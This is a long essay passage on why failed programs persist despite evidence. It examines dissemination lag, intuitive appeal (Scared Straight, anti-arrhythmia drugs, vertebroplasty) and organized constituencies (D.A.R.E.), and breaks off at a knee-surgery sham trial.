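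Among the relevant articles from 2001 and 2005, 50 of the 68 that did not mention the HOPE trial supported vitamin E, compared with 10 of the 44 that cited it. The writers who left it out may never have heard of the trial, or they may have known of it and found it inconvenient, and a count of citations can't show which.

Two other claims show that defenders may be unaware of contrary evidence, or may know of it and reject it. By 2006, a decade had passed since trials contradicted the idea that beta-carotene prevents cancer (two of them found more lung cancer among those taking it). Ten of 16 articles citing the main paper behind that idea still supported it, and nine of those ten mentioned none of the contrary trials. The trial contradicting the idea that estrogen protects against dementia was only two years old. Of the 29 articles that still supported estrogen, 15 cited the trial, so ignorance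 can't explain their support. Defenders objected, for example, that the women in the trial were too old or that it had used the wrong form of the hormone.

The sample probably overstates how much support for vitamin E persisted, since researchers who cite an old favorable study are more likely to believe it. Citations of the vitamin E papers also fell to 20% of their peak by 2006, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year were still at 55% of their 1997 level. Most of the remaining support came from specialty journals. A general physician might well have heard about the contrary evidence while a laboratory researcher working on antioxidants kept citing the 1993 papers.

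### Whether telling officials changes what they do

If missing information is the problem, supplying it should change decisions. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Brazil, where mayors have considerable personal control over local policy.

Their first experiment involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Participants guessed how much an early-childhood program would raise test scores. They could then give up some of their tickets in a prize lottery to learn what a real study had found, and they offered on average the equivalent of about $36. Their new estimate was a weighted average of their old one and the study's result:

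new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × study result

Here π is the weight participants gave the study. About a quarter of them did not change their beliefs at all. The rest gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was smaller than statistics would suggest. Under simple assumptions, π ÷ (1 − π) should grow in proportion to sample size. A Colombian study had 10.9 times the sample of a Jamaican one, but its π ÷ (1 − π) was only 1.8 times as large.

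The second experiment tested the effect on actual policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Phone interviews with the municipalities 15 to 24 months later showed that attending had raised the use of reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

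That result is encouraging but fragile. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the gain is about 4 points. The researchers also can't rule out that a plain recommendation, with no evidence attached, would have worked as well. Finally, sending a letter is cheap and offends hardly anyone, whereas ending a program means taking something away.

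American cities made less use of evidence from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) follows up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments improve their letters and emails. Each trial tested a "nudge", such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the trials and received a short report and a presentation of the results. Years later, 14 of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the result were right.

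The cities went on to use the nudge after 27% of the trials, and the results made little difference to which ones.

| Trials | Share in which the city adopted the nudge |
|---|---|
| Estimated effect negative | 25% |
| Estimated effect positive but not significant | 25% |
| Estimated effect positive and significant | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message | 67% (14 of 21) |
| City created the message for the trial | 12% (6 of 52) |

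Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the lowest third to 38% in the highest, but there were so few trials that the difference could be chance. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the large gap in the last two rows to organizational inertia. If a letter already goes out every month, changing its wording is easy, but a new letter needs someone to keep sending it. When city employees were asked what would help them adopt successful nudges, they put having their leaders make it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement* similarly reports that in Washington, evidence shaped decisions mostly when someone who controlled a budget wanted it.

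The same inertia would help keep a failed program going when it already has staff and a place in the timetable. This is an inference, because both studies measured whether officials would start something.

In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* (2024), Briscese and List came closer to the question of stopping programs by giving officials bad news. Many US states offer families small deposits to open a college savings account. In Illinois, the researchers emailed 150,000 people, some with an offer of $10, $50 or $100, and only 21 opened an account. They then surveyed 143 state officials who worked on these programs and showed a randomly chosen group of them the pilot's equally poor results.

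Those officials lowered their opinion of the incentives and, in a hypothetical budget, moved money away from expanding them. But they also became less interested in running experiments in general. One disappointing trial may make the next one less likely, which would delay the first step in the chain. Vivalt and Coville ran a related experiment with development officials in *How Do Policymakers Update*. According to Briscese and List, good news changed those officials' beliefs more than bad news did. Hjort and colleagues found no such asymmetry among the Brazilian mayors.

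Recent work suggests that officials may also have trouble telling strong evidence from weak. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees pairs of invented programs with randomly varied descriptions. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large reported effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomized experiment rather than a focus group raised the likelihood by a statistically insignificant 2.2 points, and a sample of 5,000 people rather than 20 raised it by 3.2. Respondents also rated the same study methods as more trustworthy when the reported effect was large.

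Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and their answers had no real consequences. Still, if real decisions work this way, an official who has both results could easily give more weight to an impressive success rate from a poor study than to a null result from a good trial. Help with interpretation might reduce the problem. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a US government summary, reports that decision aids can help officials use evidence when they fund programs.

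Officials may also want other things from a program. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025), in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, tested a popular Japanese scheme that gives to charity when people walk more. In a trial with 808 participants, paying people directly added about 1,000 steps a day, while the charity version had no detectable effect. Local officials and company employees, 2,400 in all, greatly overestimated how many steps the charity scheme would add. They also valued participation, public spirit and their organization's reputation, so correcting their estimate would remove only one of their reasons for choosing the scheme.

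### Where the explanation stops working

Dissemination lag works best as an explanation for the years before anyone has combined the studies, roughly 1970 to 1988 for infant sleeping position and up to the late 1990s for prison visits. The explanation is also testable, because if it is right, use should drop soon after the combined result reaches the people in charge, as happened with front sleeping.

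Prison visits and D.A.R.E. both continued even though the evidence was available to the people who decided. Illinois passed its law on prison visits after the review was published, and officials in California and Michigan already had results from trials in their own states. Interviews with school districts later showed that officials knew the findings on D.A.R.E. and had kept the program anyway.

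## Intuitive appeal: why a failed program still looks as if it works

People can know a result without being convinced by it, especially when everything they see seems to contradict it. Intuitive appeal is the impression, not based on a comparison group, that a program must work. It can come from a mechanism that sounds right, improvement that staff see for themselves, or participants' testimony, all of which even a useless program can have.

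### Why a useless program seems to help

People can judge whether a program sounds plausible without any data on its results. For example, the argument for taking teenagers to see a prison is that prison is frightening and people avoid what frightens them, so the teenagers should avoid crime. This argument sounds just as good whether or not the visits change anyone's behavior.

Visible improvement is more persuasive, but people often improve without help. One reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. For something that fluctuates around a stable average:

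expected later score = average + *r* × (score now − average)

Suppose a man's back pain averages 5 on a 10-point scale, he sees a doctor when it reaches 8, and the correlation *r* between measurements taken a month apart is 0.5. His expected pain a month later is 6.5 even if the doctor does nothing.

Families also seek help when things are at their worst. For *Scared Straight Programs Remain Popular Among Parents Despite Warnings*, Yu interviewed the officer who runs a sheriff's youth program in Dougherty County, Georgia. He said that parents who call are often at a weak point with their children. One mother, who had "tried everything", sent him two teenage sons who kept fighting, and said they had not been back since. The program may have helped them, but a family that calls during its worst month can expect things to improve soon even without the program.

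Natural recovery can also make a failed program look as if it works, since broken bones usually heal and most teenage offenders stop offending as they grow up. Patients may also report less pain after a sham treatment because they expect relief (a placebo response). Researchers can subtract these influences because a comparison group is subject to them too, but a probation officer or surgeon who sees only treated people can't make that comparison.

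Testimonials have the same weakness. Petrosino and colleagues report that in the Illinois trial of prison visits, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed unanimously supported the program and the inmates were enthusiastic, but the visitors later had slightly more contact with the police than the youths who did not visit. In a Texas trial, the boys' accounts suggested that the program had reduced their offending. According to court records, however, 36% of those who only spent 13 hours living as prisoners were delinquent again within six months, compared with 28% of untreated boys. Neither difference was statistically significant.

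### Scared Straight on television and in law

A Los Angeles television station first showed Arnold Shapiro's documentary *Scared Straight!* on November 2, 1978. According to Lundman's *Scared Straight* (1996), the film described all 17 of its teenagers as frequent and serious offenders, and reported that 16 were law-abiding three months after visiting Rahway State Prison in New Jersey. It also claimed that about 90% of the nearly 8,000 young people who had attended the sessions had stayed out of trouble.

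The film won an Academy Award. As copies of the program spread, a US House committee held hearings in 1979. CBS broadcast a dramatized version in November 1980. But The Christian Science Monitor's *'Scared Straight!'* pointed out that week that studies of the method still conflicted.

James Finckenauer, the Rutgers criminologist who ran the New Jersey trial, examined how the program had arrived at its success rates. *Scared Straight and the Panacea Phenomenon* (Finckenauer, 1980) reports that more than half of the visitors had no record of delinquency. Some of the data came from letters sent to parents and sponsors soon after a visit, and the people reporting used different definitions of reoffending. In his own trial, 89% of the youths who had not visited the prison stayed out of trouble, so young people could reach the program's advertised success rate without a visit.

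Other programs made similar claims. Petrosino and colleagues mention Wisetalk, which locked young people in a cell with parolees and claimed that only 10 of 300 had been rearrested. In 2001, guards at a Washington, DC, jail strip-searched students on a tour and defended this by citing the success of Scared Straight.

In the late 1990s, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have sent Chicago pupils on prison tours before they became disciplinary problems, according to the Illinois General Assembly's summary. An amendment removed the tours and required the prison department to produce and film material instead. The 2003 law, in force from January 1, 2004, brought the tours back and exempted the state from reimbursing Chicago for them.

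In January 2011 the cable channel A&E began *Beyond Scared Straight*, also produced by Shapiro. It drew 3.7 million viewers, the channel's largest audience for an original series launch, according to *The Many Things that are Wrong with A&E’s “Beyond Scared Straight” Program*, from the juvenile justice news site JJIE. Federal officials warned against such programs, but the series was in its sixth season by May 2014. After the Georgia sheriff's office appeared on the show, it received a surge of calls from parents.

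In Youth Today's *New 'Scared Straight' Series Backs Discredited Strategy*, Shapiro said he trusted his common sense over the research, which he had not read. He argued that judges and probation officers would not keep sending children if they saw no results: "They'd be fools, and they're not." But sensible judges can be misled if they never see what would have happened without the visit. Dan Macallair, a California youth-justice advocate, groaned when he heard about the series, but said his conversations with young people had led him to believe that SQUIRES, the San Quentin program, was helpful. In the 1983 trial of SQUIRES, participants were rearrested more often than the controls.

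### How much the 94% success rate proves

Sixteen of 17 is 94%. To see how impressive that is, suppose that each teenager had a probability *p* of being caught offending within three months without any program, and that their chances were independent. The probability that at least 16 would stay clear is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁷ + 17 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁶

The first term is the chance that none is caught, and the second is the chance that exactly one is. If *p* is 10%, the terms are 0.167 and 0.315, so a group with no program would do at least as well as the film's teenagers about 48% of the time.

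The 10% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Chance that an untreated youth is caught within three months | Chance that at least 16 of 17 stay clear |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 2% |

If the teenagers were as delinquent as the film said, their risk of offending within three months might have been 30% without the program, and the film's result would need some explanation. Among the untreated youths in Finckenauer's trial, 11% offended within six months. At a steady rate, that is nearly 6% in three months, which would make the film's result likely even without the program. But those youths may have been less delinquent than the ones in the film. Only a comparison group, which the film lacked, could have shown whether the program made a difference.

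The 1999 sequel reported that 10 of 12 new participants had stayed clear for three months. If each person had a 10% risk of not staying clear over that period, an untreated group of 12 would do at least that well 89% of the time.

Shapiro also traced the original 17 for the sequel 20 years later and, based on interviews, counted 14 as having turned out well. By then they were in their thirties, an age by which most delinquent teenagers have stopped offending anyway. One of them, Angelo Speziale, said on camera that the visit had changed him. JJIE's *Scared Straight! Graduate Plays Starring Role in Cold Case Crime* reports that DNA later linked him to the 1982 rape and murder of a neighbor, and that he is serving 25 years to life at Rahway. Shapiro's descriptions of the three failures (a bookmaker, a man who died of an overdose and an armed robber) don't fit Speziale, so he was apparently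 one of the 14 successes. His case shows how unreliable an interview can be as a measure of offending, though it doesn't show that the program did harm.

### The panacea phenomenon

Finckenauer saw Scared Straight as part of a cycle he called the panacea phenomenon. Officials and the public adopt a simple cure for a complicated problem and expect too much of it. When it falls short, they become frustrated and look for another simple cure.

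This explains why programs like Scared Straight spread so fast, but it predicts that people will move on when a program fails, as many did. Mental Floss' *When 'Scared Straight' Shocked 1970s Television Viewers* cites a 1988 *New York Times* report that at least 37 states had tried the program or something similar and that most had dropped it after seeing few results.

Finckenauer, Gavin and colleagues (1999) argue in *Scared Straight* that the programs survive failure because they fit myths about crime and punishment. A myth, in their sense, is a widely accepted belief that gives meaning to events, whether or not anyone can verify it. The relevant myth is that fear of consequences produces lasting changes in behavior. They also describe a Norwegian version of the program that ran from 1992 to 1996.

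Earlier writers had explained the film's popularity in similar terms. Cavender (1981), in *Scared Straight*, argued that the film presented crime as an individual choice and criminals as barely human, which matched existing stereotypes. Hearen and Shicor (1984), in *Mass Media and Delinquency Prevention*, pointed to the belief that crime was rising and to declining support for rehabilitation.

These accounts are plausible, but they were devised after the film had succeeded. A better test would compare failed programs that match popular beliefs with equally unsuccessful ones that don't, and see which last longer. The myth explanation also doesn't easily explain why many states gave up prison visits, since people there presumably believed in deterrence just as much.

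The belief can survive even in someone who accepts the evidence. A judge who wrote in JJIE about the A&E series had accepted that the visits did not work but could not see why, since a day among brutal inmates would certainly have frightened the judge. Adults who imagine the visit are predicting their own reaction rather than that of the teenagers whose behavior it is supposed to change.

### Heart drugs that corrected the wrong thing

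A deadlier example of a convincing mechanism comes from medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors expected them to save lives. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs, though not all for this purpose.

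The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the drugs were working by the measure doctors could see.

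In the final report, summarized by Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%) over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients treated.

Hardly any doctor could have noticed this in practice. Among 20 such patients, a doctor would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.7 without them. One more death among people with damaged hearts would not seem strange, and all the other patients' heart recordings would show improvement.

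Extra beats are a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, which here is survival. A surrogate can predict death without causing it, so correcting it may not help. The treatment can also do harm in some other way, as these drugs can by triggering lethal rhythms. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

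The authorities acted quickly despite the convincing mechanism. The trial's safety board reviewed the deaths on April 11, 1989. By the end of the month, the researchers had stopped that part of the trial, and the FDA and the manufacturers were urging doctors not to use the drugs for milder rhythm problems. Many doctors were angry to learn of the danger from newspapers.

The researchers went on testing a third drug, moricizine, which had not yet shown a significant excess of deaths. Continuing was defensible because the patients were in a monitored trial and the drug's effect on deaths was still uncertain. They stopped that trial in 1992 because moricizine was also associated with more deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the CAST result too widely, to heart conditions the trial did not study.

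### Vertebroplasty and the pretended operation

Patients' recovery after vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a broken vertebra, misled people into thinking the operation worked. The cement is supposed to stabilize the bone and relieve pain, and patients do feel better afterward. According to *Unwarranted regional variation in vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty in Switzerland*, US rates of vertebroplasty and kyphoplasty, a similar operation, rose by 741% between 2001 and 2008. The early support came from uncontrolled studies and from trials in which patients knew whether they had received the treatment.

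In 2009 two trials compared vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a fractured vertebra, with a sham procedure. For the sham in the smaller trial, according to *Analysis of the most influential publications on vertebral augmentation*, Buchbinder and colleagues inserted a needle as far as the back of the vertebra and tapped gently to imitate the operation. Patients in both trials improved, but those who received cement did not improve significantly more than those who had the sham.

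The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement that followed. *Surgical Versus Non-Surgical Treatment for Vertebral Compression Fracture with Osteopenia* pooled trials and found that cement procedures relieved pain better than ordinary care, but no better than a sham procedure in the two trials that used one. Patients who receive ordinary care know they haven't had the procedure, so trials that use them for comparison can't separate the effect of the cement from the effect of having a procedure. A Dutch group's unblinded VERTOS II trial favored vertebroplasty in 2010, but its later VERTOS IV trial, which used a sham, found no significant advantage in pain relief.

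Many specialists were unconvinced by the 2009 trials. *Results of Vertebral Augmentation Treatment* notes that numerous commentaries questioned the choice of patients, the amount of cement and the number of patients who switched treatments. *Controversial Issues in Kyphoplasty and Vertebroplasty in Osteoporotic Vertebral Fractures* (Papanastassiou, Filis and colleagues, 2014) began from the premise that doctors had used the procedures successfully for many years. It concluded that the procedures beat nonsurgical care on symptoms and X-ray measurements. But the sham trials had called that success into question, and a better-looking X-ray may be a surrogate outcome, like the suppressed heartbeats.

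One objection has more force. If cement helps only while a fracture is fresh, trials of older fractures would miss the benefit. *Early Vertebroplasty for Severely Painful Acute Osteoporotic Compression Fractures* lists five blinded trials, and these are the four larger ones:

| Trial | Patients | Age of fracture at treatment (weeks) | Cement per fracture (ml) | Better than sham for pain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
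| VAPOUR | 120 | 2.6 | 7.5 | Yes |
| VERTOS IV | 180 | 6 | 5.1 | No |
| Buchbinder | 78 | 12 | 2.8 | No |
| Kallmes | 131 | 18 | 2.6 | No |

Of the four trials, the only positive one treated the most recent fractures and used the most cement. Vertebroplasty may work for a narrow group of patients, or the positive result may be due to chance. A doctor who offers it only for very recent, severely painful fractures has some evidence from a blinded trial, but the blinded trials give no good reason to operate on fractures that are several months old.

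Use did fall. Referrals at the Mayo Clinic dropped by nearly half, and Australia withdrew public funding in 2011. Ong, Beall and colleagues (2017) argue in *Were VCF patients at higher risk of mortality* that the decline in the United States did harm. They report that patients with these fractures had a higher risk of death in the five years after 2009, and that those who had either procedure were less likely to die. But doctors may choose healthier patients for treatment, which would make the procedures look protective even if they did nothing. A 2026 review, *Osteoporosis*, still describes the procedure's role as debated.

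### How people weigh unwelcome evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The experimenters gave 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it, summaries of two invented studies. One study found that the penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The experimenters paired each research method with the first finding for some students and with the second for others. Students tended to think the study they agreed with was better done. After reading both summaries, students on both sides reported becoming more sure of their original view.

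The finding that people judge the quality of evidence with bias has held up well. In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2019), Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments and found that people on the left and the right both rate the same information more favorably when it suits their politics.

Later studies have given little support to the finding that people's views harden. The 1979 study asked students to describe how their own opinions had changed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller and colleagues, 1993) compared attitudes measured before and after, and found little sign of polarization. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, in which people generally moved toward the evidence they read, even when it was unwelcome.

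It is sometimes reasonable to be more skeptical of a study because its result is surprising. A doctor who reads one trial reporting that aspirin never relieves headaches should suspect the trial. But this skepticism is a mistake when the doctor's confidence in a treatment comes from watching patients who would have recovered anyway, because the doctor is then trusting weak evidence over stronger evidence.

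People may also give good news more weight than bad. Vivalt and Coville's development officials did this, though the Brazilian mayors did not. Even a moderate bias could matter. Suppose that a program has no effect but that, by chance, half of the small studies of it report a gain of 10 points and half report a loss of 10 points. An official moves their estimate 40% of the way toward each good result and 20% of the way toward each bad one. The estimate will fluctuate, but over many studies it will average a gain of 3.3 points. If a gain of 3 points would justify the program's cost, the official could fund it indefinitely, despite lowering the estimate after every bad result.

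## Constituencies: who gains when a program continues

The people who judge a program often have something to lose if it ends. A constituency is a group that gains money, work, standing or goodwill from a program and will defend it. Its members may sincerely believe in the program, as most of the police officers who taught D.A.R.E. probably did. This explanation depends on who turns up to argue when somebody proposes ending the program.

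The economist Mancur Olson worked out the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Applied to a failed program, it has four premises:

1. A few organized people gain a lot if the program continues.
2. The costs fall on many people, each of whom pays little.
3. The people whom the program harms usually can't tell that it harmed them.
4. Officials respond to those who make the effort to be heard.

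If all four are true, defenders will usually outweigh critics, even when the program does more harm than good in total. A simple rule shows why the critics' numbers don't help them. A person has a selfish reason to fight over a program only if

*q* × *g* > *c*

where *g* is what the person stands to gain, *q* is how much the effort raises the chance of winning, and *c* is what the effort costs. Suppose that an evening at a school board meeting is worth $50 to most people. Someone with $5 at stake will stay home even if attending would guarantee victory (*q* = 1). Someone with $10,000 at stake should go even if it raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point.

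### How D.A.R.E. acquired its defenders

D.A.R.E. began with ten Los Angeles police officers, who taught about 8,000 pupils in 1983–84. By 1991–92, an estimated 52% of US school districts used the program, according to *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program* (Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues, 1994). *Youth Illicit Drug Use Prevention* (2003), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, puts the share at about 80%. *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice* (Berman and Fox, 2009) reports more than 15,000 officers teaching the program.

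Federal money helped D.A.R.E. spread. According to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue*, the Justice Department gave the program $140,000 to expand nationally after a 1986 study for the department reported positive results. Congress then began reserving part of its school drug-prevention budget for D.A.R.E., an amount that reached $10 million by 1992. Mayors, members of Congress and presidents liked to be photographed with D.A.R.E. officers and children.

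The nonprofit D.A.R.E. America helped found a national association of D.A.R.E. officers in 1987. By 1994 the association had a branch in every state, and there were about 20,000 certified officers. Most states also had a D.A.R.E. coordinator, usually in a police or criminal justice agency. When Ringwalt and colleagues asked 35 coordinators about their duties, 34 listed advocating D.A.R.E., more than listed any other duty, and 27 listed evaluating it. Justice Department grants helped pay for the work in more than half of the states that named their funding sources, so the public was paying some of the program's advocates.

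But support for the program extended far beyond the people it employed. The same researchers asked the officials in charge of drug education in a national sample of school districts which groups were "very supportive" of D.A.R.E. and of the other drug programs in their schools.

| Group | Very supportive of D.A.R.E. | Very supportive of other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Police | 92% | 67% |
| Pupils | 90% | 51% |
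| School staff | 83% | 65% |
| Parents | 79% | 46% |
| Wider community | 74% | 47% |
| Civic groups | 62% | 47% |

These are one official's impressions of everyone else, and nobody asked the parents themselves. Still, they suggest that support for D.A.R.E. extended beyond a small group defending its income. Some people's work depended on the program, and a very large number of others each got something modest from it. Schools got a course that another agency often paid for, and police got friendly contact with children. A Massachusetts police chief told interviewers that relations with the schools had become so good that "If I need anything, I just have to pick up the phone." Police Magazine, a trade publication, argues that D.A.R.E. officers deserve honor "regardless of whether the program prevents drug abuse."

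The officials' satisfaction also had little to do with the programs' effects on drug use. Of those with D.A.R.E., 63% were very satisfied with its effects on pupils, compared with 23% of those judging other programs. But in the trials that Ringwalt and colleagues pooled, D.A.R.E. affected drug use about as much as other lecture-style programs did and a third as much as interactive ones.

### The cost to a taxpayer and the stake of an officer

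Nobody knows exactly what D.A.R.E. cost. According to Reason's *Drug Prevention Placebo*, a D.A.R.E. spokesperson in the mid-1990s estimated somewhat less than $200 million a year, while other estimates that counted all the costs were as high as $700 million. The $700 million figure works out to about $6 for each of the roughly 115 million income tax returns Americans filed each year at the time.

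| National cost per year | Per tax return | Per certified officer |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $1.74 | $10,000 |
| $700 million | $6.09 | $35,000 |

There were about 5,750 tax returns for every officer, so the amount per officer is about 5,750 times the amount per return under either estimate. So far the figures fit the argument well, since even at the higher estimate a taxpayer has no financial reason to spend an evening opposing D.A.R.E.

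However, the last column overstates what an officer stood to lose. Many officers taught only part-time, and one whose D.A.R.E. post ended would usually return to other police work at the same pay. That officer would lose the chance to spend the day in a classroom instead of on patrol, which could matter a great deal to them but was worth less than $35,000.

The sum was largely a cost to police departments. About half of the districts with D.A.R.E. told Ringwalt and colleagues that law enforcement agencies helped fund it, and officers who were teaching were unavailable for other duties. Because their own departments bore these costs, police chiefs had a direct reason to end the program as well as reasons to keep it. This may be why police chiefs, sheriffs and mayors were prominent among the officials who dropped D.A.R.E. in the 1990s. D.A.R.E. America had the most one-sided interest in the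 program's survival, since it owned the name, had no other program to fall back on and did not pay for the officers' time.

The premise about spread-out costs holds up better. Even within one city, the cost per person can be small. Blue Springs, Missouri, spent more than $1 million a year on D.A.R.E., according to the Show-Me Institute's *D.A.R.E. to Stop Wasting Time and Money*, an essay from a think tank that opposes the spending. That is about $17 for each of the city's nearly 60,000 residents. Taxpayers couldn't have worked out the federal share. In 2000 the Department of Education gave states about $439 million for school drug and safety programs, and GAO found that the department had no estimate of how much went to D.A.R.E.

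Any harm to pupils would have been equally hard to see. If D.A.R.E. caused the extra drug use that suburban pupils reported in the six-year Illinois study, it added about one drug user to a class of 27, and no parent could have known whether it was their child. WSIPP, a research institute set up by Washington State's legislature, estimates that D.A.R.E. leaves society $933 worse off per participant, of which only $64 is the cost of running it. Participants themselves bear $394 of the loss, which they would have no way to notice. The estimate is very uncertain, since the same model gives a 45% chance that the benefits exceed the costs.

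### The fight over the Justice Department's study

D.A.R.E. helped bring about the study that damaged it most. Rosenbaum (2007) writes in *Just Say No to D.A.R.E* that D.A.R.E. America encouraged the Justice Department to assess the program nationally because it expected the results to silence its critics. In 1991 the department's research arm, the National Institute of Justice, hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a contract research organization, to do the study. D.A.R.E. told its state coordinators that the study would "give us ammunition to respond to critics". D.A.R.E.'s leaders probably believed that the program worked at that point, since they would hardly have asked for a national study if they had known it failed.

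In March 1993 RTI presented its first results, including the near-zero effect on drug use, at a conference in San Diego. D.A.R.E. attacked the study in public and lobbied the National Institute of Justice to suppress it, according to Youth Today. The institute declined to publish the full report. RTI's researchers refused to change their conclusions, and Ennett and colleagues published the meta-analysis in the *American Journal of Public Health* in September 1994.

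The journal's director of publication told USA Today that D.A.R.E. had "tried to intimidate us." D.A.R.E. America's spokeswoman acknowledged to Reason that she had called the journal, but said the journal's staff did not know the article was only part of a larger study. After USA Today questioned the program in 1993, the reporter received nearly identical letters from classrooms around the country, addressed to "Dear DARE-basher."

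In October 1994 the federal National Institute of Justice published its own two-page summary, *D.A.R.E. Program*, which emphasized how widespread and popular the program was. According to *Reason*, the summary devoted two sentences to the findings on drug use and added that a new curriculum might call for a new evaluation.

It is unclear whether D.A.R.E.'s lobbying caused the institute's refusal. Institute officials said that their reviewers had found problems with the research, while the journal's editor said that its reviewers had been unusually enthusiastic. Both could be true, because the journal's reviewers read a meta-analysis, while the institute's read a long report that also covered surveys and school visits. But serious faults should have come up earlier, because RTI had sent the institute drafts throughout the project and, according to one of the researchers, outside reviewers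 had examined the work four times.

Rosenbaum, who led the Illinois study and was thus a party to the dispute, has made a more serious accusation. Berman and Fox quote him as writing that D.A.R.E. America used "high-powered lawyers to sue or threaten to sue people who criticized" the program, and that this ruined careers. They give no names or court cases, so the extent of the damage is hard to judge. One of D.A.R.E.'s own regional directors, Jim McGiveney, recalled that Glenn Levant, then head of D.A.R.E. America, had shown "utter disdain" for most of the researchers. McGiveney attributed this to personal attachment: "D.A.R.E. was his baby."

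Levant accused the researchers of attacking the police because they wanted the work for themselves, and complained that those who came to advise him were really telling him to buy their programs. He was partly right, since some of the scientists who met with D.A.R.E. had developed competing courses, and D.A.R.E. discussed using at least two outside programs before the talks fell through. Critics can form a constituency too, but a rival's financial interest can't explain why separate teams in several states kept finding the same lack of effect.

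### "Mend it, not end it"

By 1997 D.A.R.E.'s critics were influencing Congress. McGiveney remembered congressional staff meeting him at the door with printouts of studies that found the program ineffective. Its $10 million set-aside had ended, and Congress had given recipients of school drug-prevention grants two years to show results. A House subcommittee told the Justice Department to work with D.A.R.E. on a more effective course.

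Attorney General Janet Reno pressed her staff to find out whether D.A.R.E. would change, but they never considered ending federal support. "We were realists," former Assistant Attorney General Laurie Robinson told Youth Today, recalling the decision to "mend it, not end it". Officials believed the program would survive anyway, because it still had strong support in Congress and among the police. They also wanted to keep its network of trained officers, which reached more schools than any other drug program. Another reason for keeping the program was that its lessons seemed to improve children's opinion of the police.

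In May 1998 the department brought D.A.R.E. officials and about eight researchers together in a Washington hotel. Levant did not attend. Rosenbaum demanded that D.A.R.E. stop quoting his work on its website as evidence of success, because D.A.R.E. had left out his finding that the benefits faded. D.A.R.E.'s executive director agreed during the lunch break, and the discussion became friendlier. The two sides met again in October to outline a new course, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, later committed $13.7 million to develop and test it.

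Levant denied that fear of losing federal money had anything to do with the change. Reginald Robinson, another Justice Department official, said his conversations with D.A.R.E. had shown that the money was very important. If he was right, D.A.R.E.'s dependence on public funds gave it a reason to fight its critics but also gave Congress leverage over it.

The decision is good evidence for the premise that officials respond to organized supporters, because the officials gave political support as a reason for ruling out closure. The supporters had tried to protect the old course from criticism, but they ended up agreeing to replace it, which saved the organization.

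### Whether D.A.R.E. faced a stricter test than its rivals

D.A.R.E.'s defenders could fairly complain that few other programs had been studied this closely. Ringwalt and colleagues noted that even the eight evaluations in the meta-analysis were far more than existed for any other widely available drug program. The next two most popular programs, Quest and Here's Looking at You, were each in about a quarter of school districts. A district that replaced D.A.R.E. with an untested course would have avoided the bad publicity but might not have helped its pupils.

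The comparison with more successful programs was also somewhat uneven. Most of those were small university projects, run with more care than a national program can manage, and some targeted a single drug. The pupils in D.A.R.E.'s control groups had probably received some other drug education, which makes any program look weaker. That doesn't fully explain D.A.R.E.'s weaker results, because about half of the other programs dated from the same years and probably had the same problem.

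Federal lists of effective programs had a similar bias. Many programs were on the health department's register because their developers had submitted them, and by October 2002 the department had approved 41 of 718 submissions. Health officials told GAO that this process favored programs that researchers could test cheaply by conventional methods.

These reasons justify testing the rival programs just as hard, but they don't justify exempting D.A.R.E., which had been receiving money that Congress reserved for it by name. It is reasonable to scrutinize a program that seeks special treatment on that scale more closely than a course that a few schools buy.

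### Knee surgery that did no better than a sham

Surgeons have a more direct financial stake than D.A.R.E. officers because they often earn a fee for each operation. In arthroscopy for an arthritic knee, a surgeon inserts a camera and instruments through small cuts and either rinses out the joint (lavage) or rinses it and trims damaged cartilage (debridement). In 2002 Bruce Moseley and colleagues published a trial of both in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They randomly assigned 180 patients at a veterans' hospital in Houston to lavage, debridement or a sham operation in which the surgeon made the cuts but did not treat the joint.

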